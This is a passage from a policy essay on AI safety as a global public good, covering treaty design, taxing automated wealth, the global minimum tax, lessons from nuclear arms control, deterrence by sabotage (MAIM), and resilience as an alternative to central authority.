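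Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because an outbreak in one country can reinfect the rest. In 1967 smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. Barrett cites an estimate that eradication saved the world $1.35 billion a year in return for $98 million of international aid. With future savings discounted at 3% a year, the benefit was 459 times the cost. That cost excludes spending by the infected countries, which paid about two-thirds of the total. Counting all of it as an extra cost would still leave a ratio of about 150 to 1.

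The United States alone stood to save $150 million a year, which is worth $5 billion at the same discount rate, so it could have paid for the entire campaign and come out far ahead. Yet voluntary contributions were small and slow to arrive, and the campaign nearly failed. Barrett thinks governments had not understood how much they would save. Penalties would have been largely unnecessary, since the last infected country had a strong incentive to eliminate the disease and stop vaccinating. The campaign needed coordination, along with money for countries too poor to do their part.

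Protecting the ozone layer required countries to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying it, together. A ban could make every country better off, but each might prefer to keep using some. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 therefore restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Amendments in 1990 added payments to cover developing countries' extra costs.

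The earlier example shows why the entry threshold matters. Suppose that each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider $1 billion a year, and ignore what they cost the member. A state that joins still loses $8 billion on its contribution, but it avoids a $1 billion penalty from every existing member, so joining pays only if there are already at least nine members. A treaty that starts with ten members would hold together, because any member that left would face $9 billion in penalties. The other ten states would then gain by joining.

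Barrett describes this as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. According to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), such a link can achieve no more than that. Coordination can still fail if states expect too few others to join. A treaty on Atlantic tuna also threatened trade restrictions, but it had only about 35 parties, so offenders could sell their fish elsewhere. Its successes also made cheating more tempting, because there were more fish to catch.

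The Montreal Protocol worked partly because of its clever design, but also because cutting CFCs had large benefits relative to its cost. The US government estimated that halving CFC emissions would be worth 65 times its cost to the United States even if no other country acted. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which bound only 38 rich countries and had no comparable trade penalties, did much worse. Anomaly points out that CFCs had fairly cheap substitutes, while clean energy was still expensive, which helps explain why governments accepted a strict treaty on CFCs but not on greenhouse gases.

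### Sorting the AI cases

AI safety includes goods of all these kinds, and only some of them need an enforcer.

| Kind of good | What determines the result | AI example | What it needs | Enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The largest effort | A breakthrough in alignment research | Money and publication | No |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Routine safety research and testing | Agreed shares of the cost | Often |
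| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Security of model weights | Inspection, and help for the least secure | Sometimes |
| Mutual restraint | Whether everyone holds back | Not training dangerous systems | Verification | If cheating pays |
| Coordination | Whether everyone makes the same choice | A common format for test results | A body to choose the standard | No |

A published alignment method is close to a pure public good, because any developer can read it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint Safety Project partly because such research may be underfunded by default. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, while member states could jointly own other valuable inventions or license them cheaply. These benefits for members would be a club good, used to attract funding for the public one. But a method protects the world only if developers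 use it. If it makes their systems slower or more expensive, adoption requires mutual restraint among developers, which publication alone cannot secure.

Model weights are only as safe as the worst-guarded copy, since a thief needs just one. This makes security a weakest-link good, but it depends on far fewer actors than smallpox eradication did, because only the organisations that hold dangerous weights need to guard them. These organisations already have a commercial reason to do so, though they may still spend too little because they would not bear all the harm a thief could do.

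If the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as its rivals do, restraint in training resembles smallpox eradication. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is closer to the tuna treaty, and cheating may become more tempting as more rivals stop.

Standards are easy to agree on when they only make systems compatible. Blomquist and colleagues treat safety-assessment standards as a total-effort good, which depends on everyone's combined contributions, and warn that developers could move to places with looser rules. Which description fits depends on how much compliance costs. Even a costly standard can sometimes spread without a central enforcer. Limits on oil discharges from tankers failed for decades before a treaty required separate tanks for ballast water, which ports could easily check. Ports could turn away ships without them, and by 2003 the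 treaty covered almost 97% of world tonnage. A few large markets might similarly exclude AI products that don't meet a standard, but this would not affect systems that developers use only internally.

In slides on climate policy from 2016, Barrett concluded that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. That suggests looking for the parts of AI safety that states can coordinate on, rather than assuming that every part needs enforcement. Dangerous training is the part where coordination may not be enough.

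### Who calls AI safety a public good

Inge Kaul and colleagues at the UN Development Programme, whose main concern was globalisation, helped bring the idea of global public goods into international policy around 2000. *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, a chapter of their 2003 book, gives the example of civil aviation. Planes can cross the world quickly and safely only because countries have harmonised their services. In *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues argued that institutions had fallen far behind these needs and called for reforms.

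Western and Chinese scientists called AI safety a global public good in September 2024, when they met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to prepare for emergencies, set up a framework for assuring safety, and support independent research into verification.

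Others use the term for different goods. Blomquist and colleagues compare the Venice statement, which is mostly about technical safety, with the Manhattan Declaration of the same month, which treats scientific understanding of AI as the public good. A working report by Chinese academics emphasises the capacity to govern AI, and a UN advisory body combines all of these with development infrastructure. Blomquist and colleagues do not choose between them or recommend a policy. They think the framing could justify public money and international coordination, and they set out a research agenda to test whether it does.

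The UN has done more to supply shared knowledge than any other version of this public good. In July 2026 its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on the technology's capabilities and risks. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres describing its science as "available to every government". One country can read the report without leaving any less for others, and the UN needs no power over anyone to publish it.

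### Is AI itself a public good?

Chinese officials tend to say instead that AI itself should be a public good. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes it as a step towards making AI "an international public good that benefits all". The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), published by Beijing Review, calls for developing open-source AI and sharing research results, subject to intellectual property protection. Outside government, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) also considers AI systems themselves as the goods to share.

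Much of what China offered is not a public good in the economic sense. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) lists 5,000 training places for developing countries and access to a weather-warning system for 30 countries. A training place given to one official cannot go to another, and China can choose which countries get the warning system. This aid may be useful, but a state that gives aid also gains influence over the recipients.

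AI capability is non-rival in one respect, since any number of people can copy a model's weights. But it is excludable, because a developer can keep the weights secret or charge for access, and a government can block chip exports. Publishing the weights ends the developer's control over who can have them, but running the model still takes compute, which is rival and excludable.

The two claims can therefore conflict. Open weights spread the benefits of AI, but nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous, and guarding the developer's own copy no longer helps. Someone can support open models for weather forecasting and still oppose releasing the weights of a model that could design a pandemic virus. An institution with a mandate to make "AI" a public good would have to decide which kind of model it was dealing with.

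### Where the framing is weak

Some safety work is privately profitable, so developers will do it without public help. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that developers have an incentive to free-ride on data that makes models safer, but that this incentive depends on how safety affects consumers' behaviour. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The case for public provision is strongest for this second kind of safety.

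Developers may also share some work willingly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that certain safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Sharing is harder when an advance does give an edge. Safety research often improves capabilities, or needs advanced capabilities in the first place, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding a model's internal workings, for example, could help both its overseers and people trying to make it more powerful.

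Sharing such work adds a strategic cost to *c* in the linear game, and could reduce *b* if the recipient used the work to build something more dangerous. Blomquist and colleagues suggest focusing on work that is easier to separate, such as incident response and shutdown mechanisms, or passing sensitive findings through trusted intermediaries. But they list much of alignment research as hard to separate, so the work that is safest to share may not be what the world most needs.

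Some worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility could let the few companies and states building advanced AI avoid their share of it. Developing countries may suspect that common rules would slow their growth to contain a danger they did little to create. Climate negotiators faced the same complaint and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". A comparable rule for AI would put most of the cost on leading developers and their governments, while giving other countries a say and help with their own safeguards.

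The concept can also be applied too broadly. Anomaly criticises Barrett for calling human rights a global public good on the grounds that violations distress people everywhere. If the distress were the problem, Anomaly replies, covering up a massacre might provide the public good more cheaply than preventing it. The framing works best for outcomes that nearly everyone wants whatever their moral views, such as avoiding human extinction. "Human agency", another candidate in Blomquist and colleagues' list, is a less clear case because people disagree about how many decisions they should leave to machines.

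Even where AI safety is clearly a public good, the world may not need a government to supply it. States eradicated smallpox and phased out almost 100 ozone-destroying chemicals without one. Barrett doubts that abandoning sovereignty would make the world better off, because peoples want different things and a world government would inevitably favour some over others. But Barrett also counts smallpox and ozone among the relatively easy cases. No country expected to dominate the world by continuing to use CFCs, whereas a state that expected to do so through AI might give up a great deal of trade rather than stop developing it.

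## Automation and the sharing of wealth and power across borders

Even if AI never caused a catastrophe, it could leave most of the world's income with whoever owned the machines. Some writers think only a worldwide tax could then spread that income, so the world would need some global authority. They argue that as machines replaced workers, income would shift from wages to capital, meaning factories, chips, robots and other productive assets. Owners would move their capital to wherever taxes were lowest, and governments would cut taxes to keep it. Countries without AI companies would have little to tax in the first place.

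### From wages to capital

The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose.

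Full automation would break this mechanism. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that capital is abundant and machines can make a close substitute for every good and service. Extra robots would then stay useful without extra workers, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. Inequality would rise too, because ownership is much less equal than income. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public shares probably well over 0.9.

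So far, the shift of income from labour to capital has been modest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that labour's share of US income stayed at around 60% for over a century. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share has recently reached as much as 44% in US nonfarm business, leaving 56% for labour, but that it is lower and flatter in the economy as a whole. AI's part in this is unsettled, because these figures do not separate it from other causes, and labour's share of US business income began to fall around 2000, long before chatbots.

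Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income will reach zero. For it to do so, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to grow forever without its returns falling below what savers demand. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Once returns fell below that, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps when its share of income was 70% or 80%. This is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, but governments that now rely largely on taxing wages would still have to get much more of their revenue from capital.

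### A tax war between two countries

Suppose companies make $200 billion a year in profit across two equally attractive countries, and both countries tax it at 30%. Each has half the profits and collects $30 billion. One then cuts its rate to 20%, and 80% of the profits move there.

| Tax rates | First country collects | Second country collects |
|---|---|---|
| Both 30% | $30 billion | $30 billion |
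| First 20%, second 30% | $32 billion | $12 billion |
| Both 20% | $20 billion | $20 billion |

The second country does better by matching the cut, so both lose a third of their revenue and neither ends up with more capital. Each country can still gain by slightly undercutting the other until the rate falls to 7.5%. Below that, a country would collect more by charging the original 30% on the $40 billion of profits that cannot move. If 95% of profits could move instead of 80%, undercutting would remain worthwhile until the rate fell to about 1.6%.

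Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile. Robot factories could go anywhere, because they would not need skilled workers nearby, and some might operate at sea or in space, outside every country's jurisdiction. Faster growth would also let investors shift capital between countries more quickly. An investor with $100 billion in each of two countries could put all returns into the one with lower taxes. At returns of 5% a year, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after just over eight years. At 100% a year, it would have three times as much after one year.

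They conclude that a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They also expect such a tax to become harder to agree on. Tax havens are small today, so large countries can easily pressure them. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report American account holders, and Switzerland abandoned its banking secrecy. In an automated economy, a haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

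Albrecht argues that even under a perfectly coordinated tax, owners who cannot move their capital can save less, so companies build fewer machines and wages fall. This result assumes that savers require the same after-tax return however rich they become, which Albrecht calls a reasonable benchmark rather than a deep truth. The fall in wages matters most during the transition, while most people still live on wages. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it is still worthwhile.

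Governments could also tax things that are harder to move. Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin, who suggests consumption or land. Natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, so taxing them would not be enough to contain inequality. A consumption tax could raise much more, and a country could levy it on its residents wherever they kept their capital. Trammell and Patel object mainly that it would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, concentrated. But a consumption tax might make a global authority unnecessary for a rich country that only wants to give its citizens a decent income.

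### Countries with little to tax

Many poor countries grew by selling cheap labour and natural resources to the rest of the world. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI may reduce the demand for both. AI also tends to create dominant companies that serve the whole world from a few powerful countries. A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no system exists for doing this across borders, and governments care mainly about their own citizens. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that the size of these effects is very uncertain, and think that some emerging economies, such as China, may gain.

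If the two countries in the example ended their tax competition by agreeing to keep their rates at 30%, a third country with no AI companies would still collect nothing. It would need either transfers or a new rule about where companies owe tax. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing a multinational's worldwide profits between countries by a formula. If a company made $100 billion in profit and had 5% of its sales but 40% of its users in poor countries, a formula based on sales would let those countries tax $5 billion of the profit, while one based on users would let them tax $40 billion.

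Companies could also share their profits without waiting for governments. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI developers promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of $2.412 trillion plus 20% of $2.32 trillion, or about $488 billion. That is just under 10% of its profits and would give ten billion people about $49 each.

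Promising the donations early is cheap, because any one company is unlikely to earn such large profits. With a 1% chance of earning them, the expected cost today is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The clause would provide $49 a person, which is closer to a large aid programme than to a replacement for wages. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but most taxes stay within one country, whereas the donations could go anywhere. They also worry that companies would find loopholes or break their promise. A joint AGI project could do something similar by giving non-members equity shares.

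### The global minimum tax

Governments have already made one serious attempt to limit tax competition. In 2021 over 135 countries and jurisdictions backed a deal led by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The deal's second part, Pillar Two, sets a minimum tax of 15% on the income of multinationals with revenue above €750 million, wherever they operate (International Bar Association, *Unpicking Pillar Two*, 2026).

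Suppose a multinational group makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside exemptions, it owes a top-up of €10 million. The low-tax country can collect this itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven gains little by staying out, because another government would take the money. Like the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer, the rule gives states a reason to join once enough others have, and it needs no central tax collector.

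The United States withdrew in January 2025, when President Trump objected to foreign jurisdiction over American income and threatened to retaliate. A year later, the 147 members of the OECD-led forum adopted a compromise. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) explains that the compromise exempts groups with American parent companies from top-ups that other countries collect on profits made elsewhere, on the grounds that US law already taxes those profits robustly. A country can still collect a top-up on profits made within its borders. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) noted on 6 January that no other country had qualified for the exemption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so the exemption covers many of the most important AI companies. If a haven that hosts them declines to collect the top-up, no other member of the scheme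 can now claim it.

The tax has survived in a weaker form, which Milin and Georges consider better than abandoning it (*The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*). Saudi Arabia will introduce a 15% domestic top-up tax in January 2027 (Ata, 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*). Ireland expects its own to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, 2026, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax (quoted in Speck, 2026, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*). So a minimum rate can survive without driving most companies away, but much of the revenue goes to places where they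 were already reporting profits.

The other part of the 2021 deal would have let each country tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals make from customers in that country, but it stalled. African states, led by Nigeria, turned to the United Nations instead. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and plan to submit a tax convention to the General Assembly in September 2027, according to Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*. Tax abuse costs lower-income countries an estimated $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets, while the $433 billion that rich countries lose equals only 9% of their health budgets. Eight countries, all wealthy, voted against the terms of the negotiations, and the United States has said it will reject the outcome.

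### When states no longer need their people

Automation could also take away ordinary people's political power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and machines did the policing and fighting, governments would have much less reason to listen to their citizens. People might still vote, but their votes would decide less and less. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved did what its owner asked.

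A fully automated state is usually compared to one that lives off oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to urge governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It claims that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two states spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so they are better evidence that people would lose power than that they would lose income. Norway has remained a democracy with a great deal of oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the wealth arrives. That may not hold for a fully automated state, which, unlike Norway, would not need its people to work.

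Competition between states makes the problem harder for any one of them to solve. A government that kept people in charge of its economy and army could fall behind one that handed both to machines. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the states with the most powerful economies might then be those whose people have the least power, and conclude that limits on AI's influence depend on international coordination.

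Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy, because people who are no longer needed for production might still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its people's capacity for destruction would also have a motive to control them more tightly. Kulveit's reply seems right about violence, but it does not rule out that a democracy could protect its institutions before automation was complete.

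### A cure, or the same problem one level up?

A global agreement could remove the penalty for restraint, but it would not make governments need their people again. Kulveit and colleagues describe how redistribution can shift the burden from the economy to the state. Once people live on government payments instead of paying taxes, they depend on the state more than it depends on them. The same would be true of a global authority that taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income. Like an oil state, it would not rely on its people for revenue, but it would cover the whole world, so nobody could escape it by emigrating.

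The danger depends on what the authority controls. If it only sets a minimum rate and national governments collect the tax, it has no payments to withhold. If it collects the money itself, it would have less power if a fixed formula determined the payments than if it could choose who received them. Trammell and Patel would go further and redistribute capital, so that people owned productive assets themselves. Kulveit doubts this would last, because AI systems would understand new kinds of capital better than human owners and might end up owning nearly all of it.

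A few rich states with most of the AI companies and customers could prevent tax flight without a world government by enforcing a minimum tax rate, as long as the United States took part and they acted before any haven became too powerful to punish. Sharing the gains with countries that have no AI industry would take a broader treaty, and rich states would have to give up revenue. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that rich states could do this out of self-interest, to avoid a backlash against globalisation in developing countries. Rich states might also agree more readily now, while nobody knows which countries will profit most.

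A sovereign with the power to tax could collect from states that refused to pay. But unless someone imposed it by force, the AI-rich states would have to agree to create it, and states willing to do that would probably accept a treaty that required much less of them. The sovereign's main advantage over a treaty would be that it could prevent members from leaving. The United States left the minimum tax through a single executive order, and the temptation to leave a sharing treaty would grow with the profits at stake. But members of a sovereign they couldn't leave would have no way out if it spent the money badly or used it to control them.

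## Whether the world could stay safe without a central authority

The case for a global authority would be much weaker if states could contain these dangers on their own. They have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without a world government, which several famous people of the time thought impossible.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1945 Albert Einstein wrote that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain should found a world government, commit all their military strength to it and entrust it with the secret of the atomic bomb, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. Two years later, in another article excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he called world government "certain to come in time". He would have forbidden members to leave, although he saw that this could lead to civil war. A press report from December 1947, NZPA's *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of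 Preventing Atomic War*, quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell warning a London audience that people must establish a world government "in a very few years or we perish". He wanted the willing states to form an alliance and coerce the others, if necessary by war.

The US government considered a narrower plan. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical expert, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The committee did not think inspections would be enough, so it wanted the authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. As a safeguard, the authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state would end up with all of them if the authority collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

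President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN that June. Baruch left mining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. His proposal also kept the veto. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the six months that followed as a debate in name only. On 31 December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it. The Soviet Union tested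 its own bomb in August 1949.

The veto, which Baruch and Gromyko argued about most, may hardly have mattered. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed anyway, partly because of two problems that an AI agreement would also face. The first is that somebody has to make the first concession, and every order of steps favours one side. Wallace compared the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. The second is that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed secrets that the Soviet Union considered vital to its security.

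A much weaker system emerged instead. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was given the power to inspect but not to own, partly because uranium had proved too common for anyone to monopolise. Under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. The two superpowers relied mainly on deterrence, since each could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack. They had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling later allowed each to monitor the other's weapons programme from a distance, which eased the dispute over inspections.

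### Was the prediction wrong, or was the world lucky?

Russell's prediction was wrong. Nobody established a world government in the next few years, or in the nearly eight decades since, and humanity has not perished. Einstein's is harder to refute because he gave no date.

The other reading is that the world was lucky. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, list 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they think someone came close to using nuclear weapons. They argue that deterrence cannot take all the credit, because individuals sometimes prevented disaster by ignoring the rules. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, describe several of these cases:

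- In October 1962 a Soviet submarine captain near Cuba thought he was under attack. He had the authority to launch a nuclear weapon without asking Moscow, and nobody had told him that the Americans planned to drop practice depth charges. He was eventually talked into waiting for instructions.
- In November 1979 someone accidentally fed data from a test scenario into an American warning system, which then reported a Soviet attack. Officers used a separate radar network to establish that it was false.
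- In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real first strike would involve many more, and reported a false alarm.
- In January 1995 Russian radar mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from a submarine. President Yeltsin had a launch briefcase in front of him for several minutes before it became clear that the rocket would land outside Russia.

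Chatham House (2022) acknowledges that experts disagree about how close some of these incidents came to war. The incidents can also be evidence that the safeguards worked. The Americans had a second radar network to check the first warning, and Yeltsin waited.

Eighty years without nuclear war is weak evidence about how large the risk was. If the annual risk had been 5%, the world would have had less than a 2% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long, so the risk was probably lower. But the chance would have been 92% with an annual risk of 0.1%, and still 45% with an annual risk of 1%. Over the next 300 years, the world would have a 74% chance of avoiding nuclear war if the annual risk were 0.1%, but only a 5% chance if it were 1%. The nuclear record therefore refutes the claim that only a world government could prevent early destruction, but it cannot show that deterrence is safe enough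 to rely on for centuries.

Deterrence might also work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add much less strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas the value of better AI has no obvious limit. States can also detect nuclear tests from far away, and they controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. Private companies are developing AI, and outsiders can't tell whether most of their work is dangerous.

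### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) nevertheless proposes a form of deterrence for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that a state will sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. If each side knows this, neither should try to gain such control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

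The sabotage could begin with covert tampering and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and attacks on unrelated targets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It suggests that such threats may arise by default, but that they will be stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing.

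Critics doubt both conditions. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. A state could miss such a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Each side would also know that the other might strike early by mistake, which would give both a reason to strike first.

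Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line comes too late, and that developers would approach it so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay AI development. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If someone tampers with a training run, the developer can return to an earlier copy of the model.

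A delay may not be enough of a deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs $1 trillion and winning is worth $50 trillion. If sabotage is the only penalty, the state gains on average from going ahead whenever its project has more than a 2% chance of surviving. If successful sabotage also did $9 trillion of damage to the rest of the country, that chance would have to exceed 17%. Wider punishment is a much stronger threat, but it is also much closer to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally favours deterrence but sees a similar danger if developers learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, because only missile strikes will then be left.

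Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a race to superintelligence would cause these tensions whether or not anyone adopted their plan. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody seems willing to test the threshold. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down.

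They are probably right that states will be tempted to use sabotage anyway, but it is less clear that this would lead to a stable balance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists unclear red lines, poor visibility and doubts about whether the attacks would work among the differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable versions of MAIM include inspections and enforcement. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of compute, which are easier to see. Either change would make the plan more like an arms-control treaty backed by threats. It could still work without a central authority, but the two sides would have to agree on much more than they do now.

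### Defence, overlapping authorities and resilience

Another approach is to make attacks less damaging, so that nobody needs to control every possible attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that developers prioritise technologies that favour defence, such as better vaccines, air filtration and software mathematically proved to be secure. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Part of the idea is that people who can defend themselves need not give as much power to a protector. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped its people resist conquest and keep governing themselves.

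For this to work, protection has to take fewer resources than attack, reach people in time, and work against even the most dangerous attacker. Air filters, for example, will not stop a superintelligence. In 2025 Buterin suggested that if other measures proved too weak, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Under this central but very limited power, large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies, which could only approve all the chips or none.

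Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that people often manage shared resources well without either a single ruler or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, under a rule from 1517, residents could send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom argued for "polycentric" governance, in which many overlapping authorities of different sizes make their own rules. On climate change, she thought cities, regions and countries should act without waiting for one global treaty, because they could experiment and learn from each other's mistakes.

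AI governance already looks somewhat like this. National regulators, companies' safety rules, insurers, standards bodies and courts can all restrain a developer, and one may catch what another misses. But the successful communities Ostrom studied usually knew who was using the resource, could watch each other and could punish a first offence lightly. A herder who grazes one cow too many can be fined and the pasture will recover, while a developer that secretly trains a dangerous system may do irreparable harm the first time. Overlapping authorities suit problems that people can correct by trial and error. They can also deal with a potentially catastrophic problem if every developer capable of causing it answers to at least one authority that can stop them.

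Resilience means being able to absorb damage and recover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that keeping AI in a few hands would create single points of failure, and that most protection against misuse should come from defenses where attacks land, such as email filters and software updates. They and Rishi Bommasani argued for societal resilience again in November 2026. Resilience does not require states to trust each other, and a country benefits from secure hospitals and power grids even if the AI threat never materializes. But it works only if the damage is survivable and AI's effects spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

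Resilience might also make racing less attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry robust enough that reaching AGI second would not be a disaster. Another paper from RAND argues that in some plausible scenarios, the loser of the race could later pull ahead because it withstood AI accidents better. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals, as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

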